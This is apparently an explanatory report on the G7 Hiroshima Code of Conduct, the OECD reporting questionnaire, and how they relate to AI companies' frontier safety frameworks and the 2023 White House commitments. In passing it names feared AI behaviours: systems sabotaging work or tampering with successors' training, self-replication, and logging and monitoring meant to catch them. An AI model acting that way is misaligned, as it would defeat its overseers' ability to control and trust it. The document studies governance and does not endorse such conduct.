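# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD reporting framework: how they took up AI developers' risk-management practice

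## What are the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD reporting framework?

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct (the Code) is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large democracies, issued it on 30 October 2023 under the full title *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The OECD reporting framework is a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they carry out those actions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened it in February 2025 and released a second version in May 2026. The Code and the questionnaire are both part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began in May 2023.

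The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group has no founding treaty, court or permanent staff. Its presidency rotates among the members every year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. A project therefore lasts only as long as each new host chooses to continue it. The G7 turns to the OECD for work that needs continuity. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects data, compares national policies and drafts standards. It already had AI Principles, and the G7 wrote the Code to build on them.

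### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

The process takes its name from the summit Japan hosted in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The group was to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that has since partnered with the OECD. In September the ministers welcomed an OECD report on generative AI's risks and opportunities.

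On 30 October the leaders welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and the Code. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code and gave their ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider package. The ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed that package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. It combines the OECD report, the principles and the Code with a programme of joint projects. The leaders endorsed it on 6 December in the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023), where they also accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members".

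At this point nobody had a way to check who followed the Code. The G7 had promised in the Code to work on monitoring tools, and it began to do so under the Italian presidency. G7 ministers adopted the Trento Declaration on 15 March 2024. Its third annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, sets out plans for tools to monitor how organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code apply it. The G7 then asked the OECD to develop a monitoring tool. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024.

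The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD (2025) described some of the largest developers as "instrumental" in the pilot, so firms that the questionnaire is meant to make accountable helped to test and adjust it. The OECD published 25 reports that year.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) wanted it to reach smaller firms and organisations that only use AI, as well as the large model developers. More than 50 organisations pledged to report. The list that the OECD (2026) published at the launch includes OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothing retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on it, although they could still report later. OECD staff wrote in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* in November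 2026 that 31 reports had come in between June and September. Their next full analysis will draw on reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

By then the G7 had turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported on a ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026. The French chair's statement listed the reporting framework among the existing work that governments could use. It also described how providers of frontier models might identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and after release, in terms very close to the Code's first action.

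### What a voluntary code can and cannot do

The G7 offers the Code as "voluntary guidance" and asks organisations to act on it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The Code creates no licences, inspectors or fines, and it doesn't give injured people a right to sue. Each country may implement it in its own way or not at all.

In return, the G7 gained speed and reach. It finished the text a little over five months after a summit, whereas a treaty would have taken years to negotiate and then needed ratification. Countries outside the G7 could join in easily. Japan launched a Friends Group of supporting governments in May 2024, and by August 2026 its list included 69 countries and the European Union, according to 春夏冬. A common text also lets companies, customers and officials compare practice under the same headings. Legislators can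 borrow from it later, and G7 ministers wrote in December 2023 that the principles could inform their own policymaking.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the process, thinks this is too little. In a June 2025 statement, reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. Some of the companies now also ask for clearer rules. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, were the first to sign the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They counted the Hiroshima process as groundwork and named a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" as a point of consensus.

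CAIDP is right that the Code cannot replace a law, but the G7 never claimed that it could. Precision still matters a good deal in a voluntary text. Almost any conduct fits a vague commitment, so outsiders need precise ones to catch a company failing to do what it said it would do.

### The eleven actions

In the Code the G7 gives each action a heading and then some paragraphs of explanation. The headings come down to this:

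| No. | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find, assess and reduce risks at every stage, before and after release |
| 2 | Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them |
| 3 | Publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for |
| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
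| 5 | Write, apply and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks |
| 6 | Secure their systems against intruders, thieves and disloyal insiders |
| 7 | Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarks, where this is technically feasible |
| 8 | Give priority to research on risks and to investment in ways of reducing them |
| 9 | Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education |
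| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate |
| 11 | Manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

The first, fifth and sixth actions on the list concern the kind of risk management that AI companies had begun to write down for themselves. The ninth instead concerns the purposes AI should serve, and a company could neglect it completely without making any system more dangerous.

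The Guiding Principles have the same date and eleven headings as the Code, so the two are easily confused. In the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the G7 leaders promised a code of conduct based on those principles, which they delivered in the Code. The Code differs mainly in the detail under the headings. Under the first, both texts call for internal and external testing, but only the Code names seven kinds of risk to look for, which range from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Only the Code calls for tests at several checkpoints, in particular before release. Under the third heading, both texts call for transparency reports, which are public documents on the abilities and limits of each significant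 new system, but the Principles don't list what the reports should contain. Under the fifth, the Code adds that organisations should apply a risk-management framework and train their staff in it.

The documents also have different audiences. The Code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The G7 addressed the Principles to organisations that develop or use these systems, and wanted "all AI actors" to apply the Principles as far as they could. In December 2023, G7 ministers published a separate version for all AI actors, with a twelfth principle on digital literacy and on sharing information about new risks. They acknowledged that some elements make sense only for developers. With Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, the OECD now also invites organisations that use AI but don't develop it to report against the Code, even though it was written for developers.

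### Some terms

The G7 left several of the Code's central terms undefined. It uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. A foundation model is a large model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a company trains once on very broad data and that it or others can then adapt to many tasks. The G7 set no cut-off for "advanced", such as an amount of computing power used in training, so each organisation has to judge for itself whether its system counts.

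The lifecycle of a system is everything that happens to it from the first plans to daily use. The G7 divides it into design, development, deployment and use in the Code. The term matters because a single test is not enough. A model may learn to find security holes during training, but this ability may go undetected in a short test before release and appear only when a customer connects the model to other software.

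Red-teaming, a term from military exercises, means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Testers act as an attacker or a careless user and might, for instance, try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The Code lists red-teaming as one example of a suitable test under its first action, and suggests including the results in transparency reports under its third.

A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer puts one to use without having built the model. If a hospital buys a program for summarising patients' notes, the hospital is the deployer and the laboratory that trained the underlying model is a developer. Often a software firm between them has turned the model into a medical product, and version 2.0 has a separate category for these firms, called application developers. An organisation's role affects what it can reasonably be asked to do. A hospital can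 notice that its summaries leave out allergies, but it can hardly guard the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) if it has never held them.

### Dilution and generalisation

Several AI companies have published policies for severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework states which of these risks the company tests for, the level of model ability at which it acts (the capability threshold), and what it then does. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further.

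Three of the ideas that governments took up from AI developers matter most: looking for risks across the whole lifecycle, publishing a risk-management framework, and setting capability thresholds in advance. A sceptic would expect the seven governments to keep the words and drop whatever was awkward, because they all had to agree and wanted many companies to sign up. A defender of the process would reply that good practice in a few laboratories does little for safety elsewhere until other organisations adopt it. Each may be right about a different passage, so this report needs definitions of weakening a practice and spreading it that readers can check against the text.

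Dilution means that a new text takes up a concept but leaves out what it specifically required. For example, a building firm might forbid anyone to work more than two metres above the ground unless a harness ties them to a fixed point. A trade association might then write in its handbook that members should consider fall protection where appropriate. The handbook still covers fall protection, but it omits the height and the harness, so no inspector could show that a member had broken its rule.

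Generalisation means that a concept comes to cover more risks, systems or organisations while its requirements stay the same. Suppose the law requires aspirin bottles to have a cap that most small children fail to open in a set test. If the regulator then extends the law to drain cleaner and lamp oil, more manufacturers have to pass the same test.

A reader can check for dilution by comparing the company's passage with the later one on four points: who has to act, what they have to do, what triggers the duty, and what an outsider could examine to see whether they did it. Legal force is not one of these points, because the companies' frameworks also began as voluntary policies. A phrase like "as appropriate" does not prove dilution by itself, since the company's original may have been just as loose. Leaving a concept out entirely, as the G7 did with capability thresholds in the Code, does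 not count as dilution.

In their December 2023 version of the principles, the G7 ministers extended all eleven to every AI actor, to be applied "when and as relevant and appropriate". That qualification is sensible for a hospital that doesn't have the model weights of the system it uses. But a deployer that could monitor its system for misuse, and would rather not pay for it, can use the same wording to justify not doing so.

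## What is in the developers' own frontier safety frameworks?

Whether governments weakened the companies' practice depends on how demanding it was to begin with. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the G7 issued the Code. OpenAI followed in December. The idea for such frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

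At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Four more joined later. Each company set its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks and counts twelve as of December 2025. They belong to Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

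### From a named danger to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has all the usual parts of a framework, though some are looser than they used to be. It covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere, for instance in its rules for users.

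A company begins by naming the catastrophes it wants to prevent, and Anthropic names four. A model might help people with no more than a science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. It might do the work of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new one at least as deadly as COVID-19. AI systems that an organisation trusts with important work might sabotage it, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. Finally, AI might speed up weapons research or AI research so much that it upsets the balance of power between states.

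For each danger, the company then sets a capability threshold. Some thresholds depend on judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it could "significantly help" a beginner, and two careful testers could disagree about what is significant. The threshold for automated AI research looks more exact. A model crosses it if it could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as before, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

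Doubling here applies to a growth rate, so it requires more than twice a normal year's gain. If developers triple the computing power they use in a normal year, and better algorithms triple what they get out of each unit, the combined gain is ninefold. Two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress at double pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before such help mattered.

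The company also has to test its models, and to leave a margin when it does. Models improve between tests, and a clumsy tester can miss an ability that a skilled user would find, so a company that waits for a clear positive result may learn of the danger too late. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin of scale between the model tested and the threshold, and for tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they were indeed small. But it could identify two of them only because its policy contained numbers, and it responded by extending the interval to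 six months and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results.

Version 3.4 has no fixed list of tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The deadlines now apply to its risk reports, which set out the evidence, the safeguards and its overall verdict. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. It must also produce an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

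Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic maintains its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Separate AI programs, called classifiers, screen conversations for dangerous content, exempting only trusted users. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights against theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems.

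At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, jointly make the final decision on the risk assessment and on whether to go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If their case rests largely on the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

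Finally, Anthropic publishes its risk reports. It may redact passages but must disclose each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so extensive that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism, but not confidential information.

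### The promise to stop

The hardest part of any framework is deciding what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That commitment dates from the first version of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time.

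Anthropic gave this up in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks all leading developers would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers working for a powerful state and the developer's own chief executive, could misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan consists of security research, the logging described above, tests of its models' behaviour, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and reports.

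Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves. The careful developer can no longer do its safety research, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

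Every developer can reason like this, however, and if all of them do, nobody stops. Shortly before version 3.0 appeared, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies already measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The objection is serious because a promise to stop is valuable for binding a company when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that situation arose. In its defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and Anthropic now commits to acknowledging publicly when its models pose significant risks. Outsiders can examine more than before, but crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences.

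Anthropic has kept part of the old duty. It will delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety and its own protections are worse. Both conditions depend on what happens inside competitors' laboratories, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether they are met.

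Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having unconditionally promised to, but readers could not have worked out from version 3.4 when a pause would come or what would end it.

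### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the lines

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind starts from a catastrophe, identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it, and calls that set a Critical Capability Level. METR's comparison uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

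| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Help with weapons, compared with | For new weapons: a world with only the AI models of 2023 | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
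| If safeguards are missing | Delay in certain competitive situations | No release at High; safeguards also required during development at Critical | Conditions for halting both release and development |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger OpenAI has most visibly had to act on. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, handles it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. So even these three laboratories, which have worked on this for years, have no agreed list of severe risks that a government could copy.

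The row on comparisons matters because the companies compare each new model with a fixed point in the past, which lets them count small increases cumulatively. If testers instead measured how much each model adds to what people can already get from last year's models, they might find only a small increase every time, while the total grew without limit.

### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

At first the frameworks mostly concerned abilities that models did not yet have, but by 2025 models were nearing some of the thresholds. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Two cases from 2026 show in more detail what happens when a company reaches a threshold.

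OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that OpenAI was revising the framework.

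OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

The threshold led OpenAI to interrupt its own work, but OpenAI had not decided in advance what the Critical level would require. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had pointed out that the response to Critical capabilities was still missing. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details in the same four weeks it was preparing the model for release, a situation that a framework is supposed to prevent.

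For Anthropic, the difficulty was telling whether it had reached the threshold. In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

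On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors, in a filing that Zinner quotes, that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can be true, because under the policy an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But several of Anthropic's duties, including the outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply only once it has concluded that a particular model is past the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

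The outside check also had limits. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be right, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's.

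### How demanding are the twelve frameworks?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are atypical. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds (the exceptions are Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA). Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Nine say when or how often they will test.

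METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strict it was. For instance, it counted xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, although xAI describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". Microsoft sorts models into four risk levels using qualitative descriptions, such as whether a model gives an expert "meaningful uplift". Microsoft considers this flexibility useful while the science is young.

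Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how strict the twelve frameworks are. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and scored each framework on every criterion, with supporting quotations and an explanation for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

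Companies scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed, with most close to zero. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most kept discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it is fair to ask whether a young industry should have to match nuclear power, which has had decades to learn from accidents, so they also compare the AI companies with one another. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance measures such as appointing a risk officer or an internal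 auditor don't depend on advances in AI science.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and a firm may do more or less than it promises. They rated whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, covers much more than frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss used 33 indicators in six areas of company conduct.

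Where the Code or the questionnaire is vague, the companies' frameworks may have been just as vague. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these frameworks, so vague wording in a framework can make those duties vague too.

### Six features to look for

The frameworks keep changing, so a later text needs to be compared with the versions that were current when it appeared. For the Code of October 2023, that is Anthropic's first policy, which had a fixed margin and a duty to pause. For the questionnaire of May 2026, it is the versions from that spring, by which time the duty had been dropped and risk reports had been introduced. Both comparisons can use the same six features. A company can have a feature only in part, as Anthropic now has required consequences for some competitive situations but not others.

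| Feature | What a reader should find | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | A list of the catastrophes that developers must look for | A general duty to consider risks |
| Capability thresholds | A description, written before the tests, of the ability at which precautions change | A reference to "high" risk that leaves "high" open |
| Timed tests | Tests tied to dates or events, such as a release or a set increase in scale | Testing "regularly" |
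| Required consequences | Safeguards that a crossed threshold makes compulsory, and what happens if they are missing | An intention to develop safeguards |
| A named decision-maker | The office or body with the final word | A statement that senior staff take part |
| Publication with an outside check | Public results, and someone independent who has seen the evidence behind them | A report that only its author has checked |

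## Where did the wording of the Code come from?

The G7 took much of the Code's wording from promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Other passages come from the OECD, Canada and the G7's own earlier statements.

### What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments, as the American standards body ANSI reported in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study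 the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by then. The White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models that a new one would have to surpass. A company could therefore keep these commitments without doing anything further about the systems people were already using. The text has no capability thresholds and no duty to pause. Other parts are more definite. For instance, it calls for a report on every significant new public release within its scope.

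The White House also announced that it would next work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". On 12 September, while the G7 was drafting its code, eight more companies joined the American voluntary commitments, bringing the total to fifteen before the G7 finished. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

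### The list of risks

Action 1 lists seven risks that developers should pay attention to when testing. Five of them are also in the White House text, in the same order.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Systems that "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Same phrase, with nuclear weapons and non-state actors added | Match with additions |
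| Cyberattacks | Systems that "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "Aid" becomes "enable", and the capabilities are now "offensive" | Near copy |
| Tool use | "The effects of system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems | Same phrase under the new label of health and safety, with critical infrastructure added | Match with additions |
| Self-replication | Models that make copies of themselves | Same, with "training other models" added | Match with an addition |
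| Harm to society | "Bias and discrimination" | Bias and discrimination, harm to individuals and communities, and breaches of the law, including on privacy | Altered |
| Democracy and human rights | None | Threats to both, including disinformation | New |
| Chain reactions | None | One event with effects on a whole city, field of activity or community | New |

The cyber item is the closest to a copy of the White House text. After the changed verb, 27 words follow unaltered, including a remark that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a system. That remark made sense when the sentence was about cyber capabilities in general, but it reads oddly now that the G7 has put "offensive" at the front. In the weapons item, the G7 dropped a comma from "design, acquisition, or use", leaving the ungrammatical "design acquisition, or use". People composing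 a list from scratch would be unlikely to make either mistake, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the White House text or something copied from it.

The additions change the meaning of the text. "Training other models" extends an item about models that copy themselves to AI that helps build its successors, which is close to the automated research for which several companies later set thresholds.

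### Actions 1 to 8

The eight American commitments correspond to eight of the Code's eleven actions, though the G7 changed their order. Seven of them match actions among the Code's first eight, and the last commitment, on AI for society's greatest challenges, became Action 9.

| Action in the Code | White House commitment | Wording in common | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks | 1 | Internal and external testing; most of the risk list | Red-teaming becomes one method among several, and testing extends across the lifecycle |
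| 2. Deal with weaknesses after release | 4 | "Bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | A commitment becomes something to consider |
| 3. Report publicly | 6 | "Domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Risks to human rights added |
| 4. Share information | 2 | Mechanisms to "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards | Reporting of incidents added |
| 5. Adopt governance and risk-management policies | None | None | New |
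| 6. Secure the systems | 3 | Twenty consecutive words on threats from insiders | Algorithms, servers and datasets join model weights |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | 5 | "An identifier of the service or model that created the content" | Covers more than sound and images, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Do research on risks | 7 | "Proactively manage the risks" | Democratic values, intellectual property and the environment added |

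The G7 weakened some of the companies' commitments and strengthened others. In July the companies committed to setting up bounty schemes or prizes, or to including AI in their existing schemes. The G7 copied these examples but only encouraged organisations to consider them. It asked for more on security. The American commitment covers unreleased weights of models in scope, whereas Action 6 also covers the weights of released systems and calls for regular reviews of the security measures.

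Action 7 has a broader scope and a new exception. The exception is reasonable because a company can hide a durable mark more easily in a picture than in a paragraph, which anyone can rephrase.

The White House wrote repeatedly of "frontier" AI, but the G7 removed the word entirely and wrote of "advanced AI systems" instead. The G7 also dropped the rule that limited coverage to models stronger than those already released. It replaced companies with "organizations", which may include universities, public bodies and civil society groups.

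### From ten principles to eleven actions

The White House commitments first appeared in a G7 text seven weeks after they were announced. On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten possible principles for developers, each a line or two long. Eight of them are the White House commitments in slightly different words. The other two concern technical standards and "risk management plans", and the latter developed into Action 5.

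The ministers also promised further work on copyright and data protection. In October, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) added an eleventh principle, on the data that go into a model. This draft has a paragraph or so under each heading but does not list risks, mention bounties or specify the contents of transparency reports. The Code does all three, following the White House text closely. The drafters evidently used that text for the headings in September and returned to it for the details of the Code.

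The wording on watermarks is a small piece of evidence for this. In the October draft, the G7 wanted the data attached to AI-generated content to identify the model "without including user information". In the Code, these data "need not include user information", which is almost exactly the American phrase. The change weakened the protection of users' privacy, because developers may leave out users' details but no longer have to.

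The European Commission opened a public survey on the draft on 13 October. The survey asked how important each principle was, how to monitor organisations and what was missing, according to Moody's *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023). The law firm Wiggin wrote that the answers would inform the EU's position in the negotiations on the Code. The G7 published the Code seventeen days after the survey opened, which left little time to consider the answers.

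In one response, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, recommended that the G7 countries adapt the "risk-based approach" of the EU's AI Act to generative AI (CERRE, 2023). The draft already contained the phrase "risk-based approach", so its presence in the Code is not evidence that the advice had an effect. Unlike the AI Act, the Code has no list of high-risk uses.

Some passages did change after the draft. The G7 had written that organisations should not develop or deploy systems "that violate human rights" or "enable criminal misuse". The Code omits the words about violating human rights, although organisations still should not pose substantial risks to those rights. They also should not develop or deploy systems "in ways that" promote criminal misuse. Read strictly, the draft would have ruled out nearly every capable chatbot, because criminals could use almost any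 of them. The final wording is more workable but also easier to satisfy. Nothing connects these changes to a particular respondent, and the governments may have had their own reasons for making them.

### What came from the OECD and Canada

The G7 took the word "lifecycle" from the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019. The word is not in the White House commitments. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The Code's first action uses "throughout their entire lifecycle" and "unreasonable risks" in one sentence. The next sentence, on keeping track of "datasets, processes, and decisions", also follows the OECD text.

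The OECD had called for safe systems and also for systematic risk management "on a continuous basis" in each phase of the lifecycle, from planning and data collection to operation and monitoring. Governments had therefore agreed on this idea more than four years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. If the G7 weakened the idea, it weakened an intergovernmental standard as much as a company practice. The OECD had also specified that systems should be safe in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The G7 kept the word "unreasonable" but dropped these conditions, which testers could at least have used to decide what to test.

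The sentence on staff training in Action 5 comes from Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the country's industry ministry, ISED (2023), published in September 2023. The Canadian code asks firms to adopt a risk-management framework, including "policies, procedures, and training" so that staff know their duties. The G7's sentence shares nineteen consecutive words with it. The passages on incident records, cybersecurity assessments and the quality of training data also resemble the Canadian code, but less closely, and these subjects are common enough that two drafters could have arrived at similar wording independently.

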